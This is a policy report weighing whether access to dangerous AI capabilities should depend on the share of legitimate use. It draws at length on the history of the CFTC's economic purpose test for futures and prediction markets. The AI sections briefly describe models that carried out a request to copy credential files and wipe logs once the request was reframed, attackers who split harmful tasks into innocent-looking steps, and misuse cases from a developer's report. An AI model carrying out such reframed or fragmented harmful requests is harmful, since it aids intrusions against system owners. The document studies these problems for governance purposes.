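# Should access to dangerous AI capabilities depend on demonstrated shares of legitimate use?

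## What it means to tie access to shares of legitimate use

A volunteer who maintains open-source software can ask an AI model to find security flaws in the code and then fix them, but an intruder can make the same request and use the answer to break into computers that run the software. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses a similar example, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", to explain why the company had begun vetting security workers before giving them freer use of its models. In biology, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The person asking could be a vaccine researcher or someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system.

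A dual-use capability helps with both legitimate and harmful work. Most computer security skills are dual-use. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), pairs the offensive skill of writing malware with the defensive skill of writing security tools, and hiding in a network with detecting intruders there.

Governments and AI developers have to decide who gets access to a dangerous AI capability, and on what evidence. One option is a use-share test, which allows a product or capability only if a required proportion of its use is, or is expected to be, legitimate. For example, a regulator might let a company release a model's bug-finding ability only if at least nine-tenths of the bug-finding would serve defence. This is an ex ante test, a condition to be met before access begins. Under ex post enforcement, users get access first,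 and those who abuse it face penalties, lawsuits or the loss of their accounts.

How much this matters depends on uplift, the ability a model gives a user beyond what other available tools provide. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If someone had tricked a model into finding Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. The same trick today would give an attacker no uplift, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

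### Four kinds of rule

A use-share test sets access for everybody based on the fraction of all uses that are legitimate, such as how much of the bug-finding done with a model is defensive. An honest maintainer therefore loses the tool if too many other people abuse it, and an intruder keeps it if enough other people use it legitimately.

Under user verification, the developer checks who each applicant is and what work they do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an organisation to describe its security work, prove its identity and vouch for its own security controls. Anthropic may turn it down because of its main business, the legal environment it works in or the customers it serves. The listed grounds for refusal do not include the proportion of legitimate use across all Claude users. Wybitul proposes a similar approach in biology, with an identity check for moderately sensitive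 laboratory protocols and a biosafety certificate for riskier material.

A developer can also judge each request on its own, without considering who sent it. Developers usually do this with a safety classifier, an automated system that flags or blocks requests and outputs it classifies as potentially harmful. A harmless request or output that it blocks is a false positive. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, show that such judgements can be unreliable. They gave three leading models two requests for identical actions: search a company's cloud storage for files with password-like names, copy them, then wipe the logs. Because the requests opened differently, the models refused one and carried out the other. Linder and colleagues therefore recommend that developers disregard a request's stated purpose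 and rate its technical content on five scales.

For one of those scales, "Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users", experts estimate how often defenders make a given request, from never (encrypting a Windows system folder by remote control) to daily (running an antivirus scan). This is not a use-share test, because a request can be common among defenders and still come mostly from attackers. Suppose one defender in ten sends a certain request in a given month, and every attacker does. With 1,000 defenders for each attacker, 100 of every 101 such requests are legitimate. With ten defenders for each attacker, half are. The frequency among defenders is the same in both cases, but the base rate, the true proportion of harmful cases in the population under scrutiny, is different, and a use-share test needs that rate. Linder and colleagues mention the ratio of offensive to defensive use only as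 a possible future addition.

The remaining approach is to punish misuse afterwards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user whom it suspects of a violation. The policy treats blocked requests separately, and having a request blocked does not by itself mean that a user has broken a rule.

### What a use-share test has to settle

The most fully worked-out use-share test comes from finance. After the 2008 financial crisis, the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed in *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2012) that a government agency approve new financial products before sale, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. The agency would approve a product if people were likely to use it more often for hedging than for speculation. Hedging offsets a risk the trader already has, while speculation takes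 on a risk in the hope of profit. Their proposal shows the choices anyone writing such a rule for AI would face.

A rule based on shares of legitimate use has to specify what it counts. Suppose 1,000 accounts use a bug-finding model. Maintainers hold 990 of them and run ten scans a month each. Intruders hold the other ten and, because they have automated the work, run 990 scans a month each. Then 99 percent of the accounts are legitimate, but only 50 percent of the scans are. The model would pass a rule requiring 90 percent legitimate use if the rule counted accounts, but would fall far short if it counted scans. Posner and Weyl ran into the same problem. The crude version of their test compares the number of speculative contracts with the number of hedging contracts. They prefer a version, which they call more difficult, that compares the welfare lost through speculative contracts with the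 welfare gained through hedging contracts.

"Legitimate" also needs a definition. In finance, whether a use is legitimate depends on the buyer's situation and can't be determined from the contract. A breadwinner's life insurance protects a family from the loss of an income, while people in eighteenth-century England bought policies on politicians' lives as bets. In computer security, the nearest equivalent to the buyer's situation is permission. Penetration testers are paid to break into systems at the owner's request, and Anthropic says that who is doing such work, and under what authorisation, separates the legitimate case from the harmful one.

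Some uses can't be classified by whether the user had permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company had disrupted, describes a criminal who claimed to have collected "bug bounties" of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he or she had broken into and extorted. Firms pay these rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Someone counting uses would have to decide whether the search for the reported flaws was defence. State hacking is even harder to classify, because an intelligence service that enters a foreign network may be following its own country's law while breaking the other country's.

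The required share of legitimate use can be set almost anywhere. Posner and Weyl set it at half. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, was more lenient. Its test, in the 1999 text of *Appendix A to Part 5*, was whether traders would use a contract for hedging or pricing "on more than an occasional basis", which leaves room for speculators to do most of the trading. A regulator might think 99 percent too low for a capability that could help someone attack a power grid.

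Finally, someone has to prove the share of legitimate use, and Posner and Weyl place that burden on the applicant. They argue that a firm planning to sell a new product has already estimated who will buy it, so the agency need only check the firm's calculations and data. With AI, the burden can hardly fall on the individual user, because a maintainer can prove who she is but doesn't know what everyone else does with the model. That leaves the developer, who holds the logs, or a regulator, who would have to obtain them. The choice matters most when there is little evidence, because a capability then stays closed if the developer must prove legitimate use and stays open if the regulator must prove the opposite.

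### Forecasts and records

The CFTC text covers contracts that "can be expected to be, or has been, used" for hedging, and showing expected use requires different evidence from showing past use.

A forecast has to rely on indirect signs. For hedging demand, Posner and Weyl would count the people whose income falls when the product pays out; for life insurance, those are breadwinners with dependants. Speculative demand is harder to predict. They suggest, among other things, asking professional forecasters what the product is worth. The more the estimates differ, the more there is to bet on, and the more gambling the agency should expect. The agency could also check which features of past products went along with heavy speculation. An AI developer could try something similar with logs from earlier models, though a new model may attract new users because it can do things the old one couldn't.

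Posner and Weyl concede that the amount of gambling on life insurance would have been very hard to estimate in advance. As a fallback, they propose provisional approval. The agency lets the product onto the market, later uses its legal powers to get the sales data from insurers, and bans the product if it is used mostly for speculation. Irregular, an AI security company that employs most of Linder's co-authors, suggests a version of this for AI in *Navigating Dual-Use*. Developers would grant provisional access and review how people use it.

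A record of use is better evidence than a guess, but only about the people who had access and the terms on which they had it. A year of clean logs from a few hundred vetted security firms is weak evidence about what the general public would do. A developer can get a record of public use only by giving the public access, and by then the harm that the test was meant to prevent may already have happened.

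### The case for and the case against

That worry about timing is the main reason to want a test before access is granted, because some harm cannot be undone. In one operation described in Anthropic's misuse report, an actor whom the company connects with Russian espionage broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but closing an account does not bring back stolen records.

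The other argument in favour is that a company launching a product has studied its customers, so a rule requiring it to show its findings gives the work to the party that already has the knowledge. This applies only partly to AI. A bank designs a derivative for particular buyers, but an AI developer sells bug-finding as part of a general model that students and accountants also use, so it may have no separate study of demand for bug-finding to hand over.

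The test is hard to apply because it is difficult to see what people use a thing for. The economist John Cochrane made this objection to Posner and Weyl soon after their paper appeared. In *FDA for financial innovation*, Cochrane (2012) pointed out that the real FDA has a clear and objective definition of a good drug and an objective way to test for it, the randomised trial, while a financial FDA would have neither. For AI, his point about definitions is perhaps a little weaker, since "did the owner of the system agree to this?" is often a plainer question than "was this trade a hedge?". His point about testing is stronger. An inspector can visit the field of a farmer who hedges a wheat crop, but a user who tells a model that the target is "my own system" has only made a claim. Irregular adds that attackers can also split a harmful job into steps that each look innocent.

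Even a perfectly measured share of legitimate use wouldn't show how severe the misuse was. Linder and colleagues note that the benefits of defensive use spread across a great many people, while a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate part of the total harm. One extortionist in Anthropic's misuse report broke into a single software provider and from there took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In a count of accounts, that might be one bad user among thousands of good ones. Anthropic already lets severity override frequency in its rules. It blocks some techniques on its Fable 5 model, such as evading security software, because they can do so much damage, even though it acknowledges that defenders regularly practise them.

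Posner and Weyl set aside their own test when a better rule is available. For life insurance, they prefer the old legal rule that only a person who would lose by the death may buy the policy. They would extend that approach to other products where a court can easily tell afterwards which buyers had a real interest to protect. If the same reasoning holds for AI, a use-share test should apply fairly narrowly, to capabilities where there is no practical way to separate legitimate users from the rest.

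### Where such tests exist

US futures regulation is a useful comparison because the regulator judged a whole product by its expected uses, as a use-share test would. Export control is a useful contrast because officials carry out end-use checks on particular buyers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General divides these into checks before a licence is issued and verifications after shipment.

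As of December 2026, no government or developer has published a numerical use-share test for AI. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a category of activities "almost always used maliciously", such as ransomware, that the company blocks by default. For Fable 5, Anthropic treats activities where use "tends towards defense" as low-risk, but still blocks many of them as a precaution. It attaches no percentage to either phrase. Wybitul proposes that experts assess how often each piece of sensitive knowledge serves harmless and harmful ends, which resembles a use-share test, but he sets no cut-off. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* sorts access into three levels according to how dangerous the capability is and which defenders need it.

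*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a June 2026 White House order that provides for the US government to preview certain models before anyone else. The threshold that determines which models the order covers is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it takes expected use into account.

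## The economic purpose requirement for futures contracts

A futures contract sets a price today for a sale months from now. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling, 2003), a report for the US Congress, gives the example of a trader who commits in February to buy 5,000 bushels of corn at $2.20 each. If the price rises to $2.30 by summer, the trader can buy at $2.20, sell at $2.30 and keep the $500 difference. The seller may be a farmer who feared that prices would fall by autumn and who will now get $2.20 a bushel whatever happens. The farmer is hedging and the trader is speculating with the same contract. Each needs a deposit of only about $500 to trade corn worth $11,000. According to Jickling, traders settled only about 0.7 percent of US futures contracts by delivering the goods.

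A farmer can't hedge unless somebody takes the other side. Purcell and Valdez (1976), in *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act of 1974*, consider speculation highly important because futures trading becomes hazardous for everyone when there are too few buyers and sellers. A rule that drove speculators out would therefore hurt hedgers too. Dangerous AI capabilities are different, because a software maintainer who scans her own code for flaws gets no help from the intruders who scan it.

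Futures prices are also useful to people who never trade futures. A grain merchant may offer farmers the Chicago futures price less ten cents, a practice known as price basing. Hedging and price basing are the two uses the CFTC had in mind when it required futures contracts to have an economic purpose.

### From the House bill to Guideline No. 1

The US government once held large stocks of the main crops and released them whenever prices looked likely to jump. Purcell and Valdez describe how farming shifted towards the open market in the early 1970s and prices began to swing more widely. Merchants and food processors hedged more, and the swings attracted speculators hoping for large profits. Congress responded in 1974 by creating the CFTC and giving it control over nearly all futures trading.

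The House of Representatives wanted the new agency to reject contracts that nobody in the underlying trade needed. Under its bill, H.R. 13113, an exchange had to demonstrate either that producers, merchants or consumers would use the contract's price to set their own prices, or that firms handling the commodity would use the contract to hedge. The exchange needed to prove only a reasonable expectation of such use, because the contract did not exist yet.

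According to Omarova's *License to deal*, a law review article on government approval of financial products, the futures industry objected to the House bill's economic purpose test, arguing that it was difficult to predict how people would use a new product. The Senate then replaced the explicit test with a vaguer one, under which an exchange had to show that trading in the contract "will not be contrary to the public interest". Congress enacted the Senate's version, but the committee that reconciled the two bills wrote in its report that the Senate's broader language included the concept of the House's economic purpose test. The CFTC concluded that every contract had to pass both an economic purpose test and a wider public interest test.

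In June 1975, the CFTC issued Guideline No. 1, which required an exchange to make an affirmative showing that commercial users were "reasonably expected" to rely on the contract for hedging or price discovery, "on more than occasional basis". The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule that includes a history of the test, quotes the guideline's wording. By 1999 the test was whether people could be expected to use the contract, or had used it, "for hedging and/or price basing on more than an occasional basis".

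That is a low standard, far below a majority. Suppose ten grain merchants hedge with a contract every week and make 3 percent of the trades, while speculators make the other 97 percent. The merchants use the contract on more than an occasional basis, so it passes. Posner and Weyl's threshold of one half would exclude it. The words "and/or" make the standard even easier to meet, because a contract that no merchant hedges with can still pass if merchants base their prices on it. Omarova quotes a stronger-sounding expectation from the leading treatise on futures law, "a solid base of commercial hedging or pricing participation", but that doesn't include a number either.

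The guideline's test, like the frequency scale of Linder and colleagues, depended only on whether legitimate users would appear regularly, not on how many other users there would be. It therefore set no required share of legitimate use.

### How an exchange applied

Until the end of the 1990s, an exchange needed the CFTC's permission for each new futures contract. The CFTC's 1999 text of the guideline lists what the exchange had to submit. For a crop contract, the process went roughly as follows.

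The exchange first set out the contract's rules and described the cash market, meaning the trade in the crop itself. The CFTC accepted existing studies by trade groups, academics, government bodies or consultants, so the exchange did not have to commission new research. If the same crop already had an active contract, the exchange only had to describe how the new one differed.

The exchange then filled in a fifteen-line chart covering matters such as crop grade, delivery points, storage facilities and delivery months. On each line, it explained how its proposed term matched normal practice in the cash market or why it differed.

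To guard against manipulation, the exchange also estimated how much of the crop would be available for delivery in the leanest months. A trader who holds contracts for more grain than sellers can find could demand almost any price from them. The CFTC therefore expected the exchange to cap each speculator's holdings in the delivery month at a quarter of the estimated supply. If eight million bushels were available in the leanest month, the cap would be two million bushels, or 400 contracts of 5,000 bushels each.

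Some futures contracts pay out in cash according to a published price or index. The exchange had to show that this price was reliable, public and hard to manipulate. If the exchange calculated the price from its own survey of dealers, the guideline suggested polling at least four firms that did not trade for themselves, or eight that did. When the exchange produced the price itself or took it from an outside party, it also had to supply evidence that the price was "acceptable for hedging", which was about as close as the standard form came to a question about economic purpose.

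The question about actual or expected use was in the last item, and exchanges had to answer it only "as specifically requested". In 1975 every applicant had to show such use. The CFTC dropped the separate justification in 1992 because, it said, a contract's economic purpose was "often implicit, or encapsulated" in the proof that its terms met the guideline. In other words, if a contract tracked a real market closely and was hard to manipulate, the CFTC would normally assume that somebody had a use for it. The 1999 text omitted the hedging question for options, which give the holder a right but no obligation to trade.

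The CFTC judged the application. It published proposals of major economic significance for public comment and consulted other agencies. For futures on US government debt, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had at least 45 days to respond. From 1983 the CFTC generally had up to a year to decide. In 1997, after exchanges complained about the delay, it created a fast track that automatically approved certain contracts after ten days and most others after 45, unless the agency objected. Ten days is enough time to check a contract's terms, but leaves little time to study independently who will trade it.

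A contract that has never traded has no record of use, so the evidence had to come from the underlying market. For example, the CFTC approved a futures contract on barge freight rates in 1992. An exchange could show how much shippers spent on barges, how far rates moved and how many firms lost money when rates rose, but not that those firms would hedge with futures rather than sign long-term deals with barge owners or accept the risk. The industry had made this objection in 1974, and the guideline dealt with it mainly by requiring very little evidence.

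The words "or has been" in the guideline allowed the CFTC to review a contract again once it had a trading history. The CFTC could ask for evidence "on a continuing basis", and it had data on large traders to compare with what the exchange said.

### Approvals and refusals

According to the CFTC's history of the test, the agency never prohibited a futures contract for lacking an economic purpose.

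The CFTC interpreted economic purpose broadly. It approved futures on mortgage-backed certificates (1975), interest rates for dollar deposits held abroad (1981), a stock index (1982) and the consumer price index (1985). In the 1990s it approved futures on catastrophe insurance, wheat yields in North Dakota and temperatures in Atlanta. Each contract met the requirement because somebody might plausibly use it to hedge. An electricity company, for instance, loses money in a mild winter, and a pension fund loses money when shares fall. The CFTC did not have to compare the hedgers with the rest of the market.

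The CFTC wrote this history to support a proposal to abandon the test, so it had a motive to make the test look useless. Still, one counterexample would refute the claim, and Omarova, who is far more sympathetic to product approval, doesn't mention any.

Much less is recorded about outcomes short of refusal. The CFTC's history gives no totals for the contracts that the agency approved between 1975 and 2000, that it delayed, that its staff persuaded exchanges to change, or that exchanges withdrew, so it can't be used to calculate an approval rate. Omarova reports that the CFTC seldom used its formal power to order changes to a contract's terms, but that the threat made exchanges responsive to the agency's comments. Much of the screening presumably happened in these discussions and left few public records.

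One dispute did become public, and it concerned two of the oldest futures contracts. In December 1996 the CFTC notified the Chicago Board of Trade that the delivery terms for its corn and soybean futures no longer gave enough protection against manipulation. The exchange changed the terms, and the CFTC approved the contracts in May 1998. The dispute was about where sellers could deliver the grain, not about whether farmers and merchants used the contracts to hedge.

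There is no tally of approved contracts that then attracted little trading, but they were common enough that the 1999 form allowed for them. An exchange could borrow a term from an earlier contract without explaining it only if that contract was "nondormant". If a contract was dormant, the original forecast that it would serve hedgers more than occasionally had been wrong, because nobody was trading it.

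A CFTC advisory committee thought in 1976 that such failures did no harm, because people generally just don't trade a contract that fails. It argued that a successful new contract can greatly benefit the economy. Futures prices guide decisions about what to grow, store and consume, so the committee expected any actively traded contract to bring benefits unless it had some flaw. It feared that a requirement for proof in advance would be hard to apply and would hold back innovation. The committee also said the CFTC already refused contracts only when it found that trading them would be against the public interest. If so, the burden of proof had in practice shifted to the agency about a year after Guideline No. 1 placed it on the exchange.

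The committee's argument assumes that an unwanted futures contract is harmless and that heavy trading indicates real usefulness. The first assumption seems right. The second is weaker, because people also trade heavily when they enjoy gambling. Neither applies well to AI, because a hacking capability with few users can still do great damage, and heavy use of it might indicate misuse.

Exchanges criticized the test again at congressional hearings in 1982. Clayton Yeutter of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange said that the marketplace should decide whether a lawful contract was useful. Alvin Donahoo of the Minneapolis Grain Exchange complained that the approval process was costly and slow. Congress did not change the test for another eighteen years.

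### Repeal and self-certification

During the 1980s banks began to compete with the futures exchanges by selling swaps, privately arranged contracts that do much the same job as futures. An airline worried about fuel prices, for example, could hedge with either. But a swap needed no approval from the CFTC, whose tests applied only to contracts traded on exchanges. By June 1999 the market in swaps and other off-exchange derivatives stood at $81.4 trillion, measured by the sums on which the payments were calculated. Jickling cautions that this figure greatly exaggerates the money at risk, but the market had clearly grown.

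The exchanges argued that regulation put them at a disadvantage against swap dealers and foreign rivals. Their supporters added that CFTC-style regulation was unnecessary in most of the markets where it applied and that it slowed innovation. Jickling reports that others believed deregulation could expose traders to serious risks and endanger the stability of the global financial system. They could point to the reasons for the 1974 act, which were that manipulation and excessive speculation in derivatives can distort the price of the underlying goods and, in extreme cases, cause a panic. In 1999, a group made up of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the CFTC took a middle position. It thought financial futures were harder to manipulate than futures on physical goods, so it favoured deregulating them except where firms marketed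 them to small investors.

Both sides argued mainly about manipulation, stability and competition, and very little about economic purpose. By then the CFTC no longer routinely asked exchanges to prove that hedgers would use their contracts.

In November 1999, a few months after three large exchanges petitioned for relief, the CFTC allowed exchanges to list new contracts on their own certification. Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000. The House Committee on Agriculture's *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2000), the report on an earlier version of the bill, lists the bill's purposes, which include eliminating "unnecessary regulation", promoting innovation and turning the CFTC towards overseeing the markets. The act repealed the public interest requirement for futures, and the CFTC withdrew Guideline No. 1.

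Congress replaced the old requirements with standards for the exchange as a whole (Kloner 2001, *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*). An exchange must prevent manipulation, ensure fair trading, discipline members who break its rules, and comply with eighteen "core principles".

Exchanges can now self-certify new contracts. An exchange declares to the CFTC that a contract complies with the law and can list it on the next business day. The CFTC can suspend the listing if it suspects a false certification, and it can bring an enforcement case if the contract turns out to be easy to manipulate. An exchange may still ask for official approval, but it no longer has to wait for an answer, which might once have taken a year, or say who will use the contract.

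### The test returns for event contracts

An event contract pays out if a particular thing happens. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents suggests that traders see a 60 percent chance. Platforms that specialise in these contracts are called prediction markets.

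The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, allows the CFTC to ban an event contract that involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar, if the agency finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The provision does not mention hedging, but senators discussed it on the floor. Dianne Feinstein said that the CFTC should be able to treat a contract as gaming "if the predominant use of the contract is speculative". Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, wanted to stop contracts that "exist predominantly to enable gambling" and gave contracts on the Super Bowl and the Kentucky Derby as examples.

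"Predominant" is a much tougher standard than "more than occasional". The contract in which hedgers make 3 percent of the trades would have passed under Guideline No. 1 but would fail under Feinstein's version. Her version is close to the one Posner and Weyl proposed two years later.

The CFTC first used the new power in 2012, when it barred the North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex) from listing contracts on election outcomes. The agency took the senators' conversation as a sign that Congress wanted the economic purpose test back. In 2020 it opened a review of the exchange ErisX's contracts on National Football League games, and its staff drafted an order against them. ErisX withdrew the contracts before the commissioners voted.

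The CFTC revived the economic purpose test most fully in 2023, after Kalshi, a prediction market, certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The agency ruled that the contracts involved gaming, because buying one meant staking money on an election, and unlawful activity, because many states prohibit bets on elections. It then applied what it called "a form of" the old test and found that the contracts were of no use for hedging and served no pricing function. It also worried that they could damage the integrity of elections. It banned the contracts on all these grounds together.

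Kalshi sued, and in 2024 a federal district court in Washington ruled that the CFTC had exceeded its authority. The court held that a contract "involves" gaming only if its underlying event is a game. An election is not a game, so the special power did not apply. The court therefore overturned the ban without deciding whether the CFTC could apply an economic purpose test to contracts that do fall within the power, such as those on football.

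The CFTC appealed but dropped the appeal in 2025, after the presidential election and a change in the agency's leadership. In February 2026 it also withdrew a 2024 proposal to ban all event contracts in the listed categories, including those on elections. The agency's new chairman, Michael Selig, called that proposal a "frolic into merit regulation" (CFTC, 2026), meaning regulation in which officials decide whether a product is worth having.

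The agency's own proposal followed in June 2026 and rejected the reasoning of the 2012 Nadex order. The agency argued that Congress knew about the economic purpose test and left it out of the text, that Feinstein and Lincoln seem to have been talking about different kinds of contract, and that courts give little weight to floor speeches in any case. These are good arguments that Congress did not require the test, but weaker arguments that the CFTC may not use it, because the law lets the agency define "the public interest", and from 2012 to 2023 its definition included the test.

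Under the June proposal, a "reasonable potential" for hedging or pricing would count significantly in a contract's favour, but a contract without it could still be acceptable. The CFTC would have to find against a contract before banning it. The proposal also recognises that a contract's price may provide useful information. The price of a contract on a sports team, for example, might help nearby hotels and restaurants to plan.

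This addition matters more than any change in the threshold could, because once informing the public counts as a legitimate purpose, every speculative trade contributes to it and the share of speculators stops mattering. Sports reportedly account for over 85 percent of trading on Kalshi, and few of those traders can be hedging. The CFTC would exclude games of pure chance, whose prices inform nobody. It would also probably reject contracts on player injuries, referees' decisions, single plays and games below college level. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service reply that many event contracts, including those on sports, are purely speculative and have no redeeming value.

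The rules were still changing at the end of 2026. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October the CFTC excluded bets with licensed bookmakers from the legal definition of a swap and proposed to add event contracts to it. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* says the aim is to confirm that prediction markets are outside the authority of the states, many of which regard sports contracts as gambling. According to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026), another rule subjects event contracts to futures-style reporting from 29 January 2027 and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities.

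On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved the final version of its June proposal. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) notes that the press release did not describe the provisions, so it is unclear from the announcement alone whether the final rule treats hedging as the proposal did.

### What the test kept out

A test can work without a single refusal if exchanges don't propose what they expect the regulator to reject. The treatise that Omarova quotes took this view of the old regime, stating that a futures contract with no commercial purpose "faces long odds of ever being approved". In the ErisX case, the exchange withdrew its contract after staff objected, so a count of formal bans would not include it.

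The timing of later listings suggests that this deterrent effect was modest, at least for event contracts. If the economic purpose test had been holding back many gambling products, they should have appeared soon after 2000, when exchanges could certify their own contracts and the CFTC did not yet have the special power it gained in 2010. But exchanges listed an average of only five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020. The number rose to 131 in 2021 and to about 1,600 in 2025, after the Kalshi ruling and the change of leadership at the CFTC. This is weak evidence, because the 2010 law and the Nadex order probably discouraged exchanges for much of that period, and online betting was already growing in the later years.

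The application process did filter for sound contract terms. An exchange had to know the cash market, find enough deliverable supply or a trustworthy price, and limit how much any one speculator could hold. A contract that met these conditions was more likely to suit hedgers, which is why the CFTC was willing to infer its economic purpose from its terms. But the conditions applied to the contract's design, and an exchange could meet all of them without knowing what proportion of its customers would be speculating.

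The test did not limit speculation outside the exchanges. Swaps never had to pass it, although people used them for the same purposes as futures. Even on the exchanges, the CFTC doubts that a test that let through futures on stock indices and catastrophe insurance would have stopped the products that Feinstein blamed for the financial crisis.

The CFTC counted economic purpose against a contract only in the Nadex and Kalshi orders, after Congress had repealed the original requirement. Both orders concerned elections, and the CFTC had a separate objection to at least the Kalshi contracts. It had also moved away from its lenient 1975 test of whether some people would regularly hedge with a contract, towards the senators' concern with a contract's main purpose.

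An AI rule that copied the wording of Guideline No. 1 would probably be just as easy to satisfy. Even ransomware, which Anthropic blocks by default, could qualify. A security firm that builds imitation ransomware every month to test its clients' backups would be using the capability on more than an occasional basis, which would be enough under the CFTC's standard to open it to everyone.

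## How regulators counted hedging and speculation

Guideline No. 1 never required the CFTC to calculate what share of trading was hedging, but the agency collects data that can be used to estimate it. The CFTC can tell only roughly how much of a market is hedging, even though futures are unusually easy to count. Trading goes through exchanges, brokers must report every large position daily, and traders who lie about their business risk criminal penalties.

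### Large-trader reports

Every futures contract has a buyer, who is "long", and a seller, who is "short", so total long positions always equal total short positions. Open interest is the number of contracts not yet closed out or settled.

Each day, exchanges report to the CFTC the positions of their clearing members, the firms that settle trades with the exchange for themselves and for customers. The totals don't identify the customers. In an example on the CFTC's market data page, the customers of a fictitious Firm A are long 2,450 corn contracts and short 1,810. One trader might hold all the long contracts, or hundreds might share them. A trader who split a large position between two firms would not stand out at either.

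The CFTC therefore also makes brokers and clearing members report each trader whose position reaches a set level, which ranges from 25 contracts in some markets to over 1,000 in others. If the level is 200 and a miller holds 210 contracts for December and 15 for March, her broker must report all 225 because her December position is over the level. These reports usually cover 70 to 90 percent of a market's open interest.

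The broker files a form identifying each new large account, and the CFTC can then require the trader to complete Form 40. The trader must state who controls the trading, what the owner's business is and whether the account hedges a risk in the cash market. The CFTC uses the answers to combine accounts that belong to the same trader. It also compares the brokers' reports with the exchanges' totals. If a clearing member has a very large position but reports hardly any large traders, the CFTC asks the exchange why.

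According to the CFTC's 2009 *Disaggregated Explanatory Notes*, the agency asked large traders for a new Form 40 every two years and could audit the answers.

### Commercial and non-commercial traders

The CFTC publishes totals from this data in its weekly Commitments of Traders reports, which cover markets with at least 20 large traders. Each report shows positions at Tuesday's close, so traders who hold no position overnight don't appear in the figures, however much they trade during the day. Brokers send the data on Wednesday morning, staff check and correct it, and the CFTC publishes the report on Friday afternoon.

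The oldest version of the report divides large traders into commercial and non-commercial, which people often read as hedgers and speculators. The CFTC generally classifies a trader as commercial if it states on Form 40 that it has business activities "hedged by the use of the futures or option markets". All of that trader's positions in the commodity then count as commercial, according to the CFTC's *Explanatory Notes*. If a grain company hedges with 1,000 wheat contracts and bets on the price with another 500, the CFTC adds 1,500 to the commercial total. The same company can be commercial in wheat and non-commercial in gold, but it can't be both in the same commodity.

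The CFTC acknowledged in 2009 that its staff classify "traders not their trading activity" and cannot be certain that all of a grain producer's trading is hedging. According to the agency's *Commitments of Traders (COT) Reports Descriptions*, staff do not know why a trader holds a particular position, so they classify traders by their main line of business.

The classification of a firm that does several kinds of business can depend on how the firm is organised. If a bank hedges through one subsidiary and manages clients' money through another, the CFTC classifies each separately. If the bank runs all its futures trading through one office, CFTC staff decide which activity predominates and classify all the trading under it. The published share of hedging would differ between the two cases even if the bank held the same contracts for the same reasons.

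CFTC staff check whether the largest traders' descriptions of themselves are reasonable, and can reclassify a trader if they learn more about how it uses the market. Traders also change category when they file a new Form 40. The CFTC lists this among the ordinary reasons for a sudden change in a category's positions, so the apparent share of hedging can change without anybody buying or selling. The agency doesn't revise old reports. When it introduced new categories in 2009 and wanted figures for the previous three years, it had kept no history of its classifications and had to apply the recent ones to old positions.

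Small traders add more uncertainty, because nobody classifies them. Suppose commercial traders hold 45 percent of the positions in a market, large non-commercial traders hold 35 percent and small traders hold the remaining 20 percent. The hedging share is 65 percent if the small traders are all farmers protecting a crop and 45 percent if they are all amateur speculators, so it could be above or below a threshold of one half.

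Swap dealers were the hardest traders to classify. A pension fund that wants to profit from rising commodity prices can buy a swap from a bank, and the bank can then buy futures to avoid losing money if prices rise. The bank is hedging, but only because its client has taken a position on prices. The original report counts the bank as commercial. After a staff study recommended separating such banks from farmers and merchants, the CFTC began a more detailed report in September 2009 that gives swap dealers their own category. Even with that category, readers can't tell how much of the dealers' trading serves clients who are hedging, because a client may be a hedge fund or an airline worried about fuel prices.

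More detailed reports would help outsiders judge the mix of hedging and speculation, but they could also expose individual traders, whose positions the CFTC must by law keep confidential. In spring 2026, the agency asked for comments on the reports for the first time in twenty years. FIA (2026), a futures industry group, wanted them to be more detailed and more frequent. MFA, the hedge funds' trade group, warned in its *Review of the Commitments of Traders Reporting Program* (2026) that rivals could work out a large trader's strategy by comparing successive reports, especially in markets with few participants. It did want the CFTC to split up the catch-all category "Other Reportables", but only where each new group would include at least four traders.

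### Position limits and the hedging exemption

The CFTC can restrain a large speculator without knowing what share of all trading is speculation. A position limit caps the number of contracts one trader may hold, but traders can exceed it for what the law calls bona fide hedging.

Dan Berkovitz (2009), then the CFTC's general counsel, traced the origin of these rules in *Position Limits and the Hedge Exemption, Brief Legislative History*. Wheat prices swung violently in early 1925, and government investigators mainly blamed a small number of professional speculators. They singled out five traders who were each dealing in more than two million bushels. The investigators found no concerted attempt to manipulate the market and concluded that trading on that scale could cause such swings by itself. Congress authorised position limits in 1936, and two years later regulators set the limit for grain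 at two million bushels.

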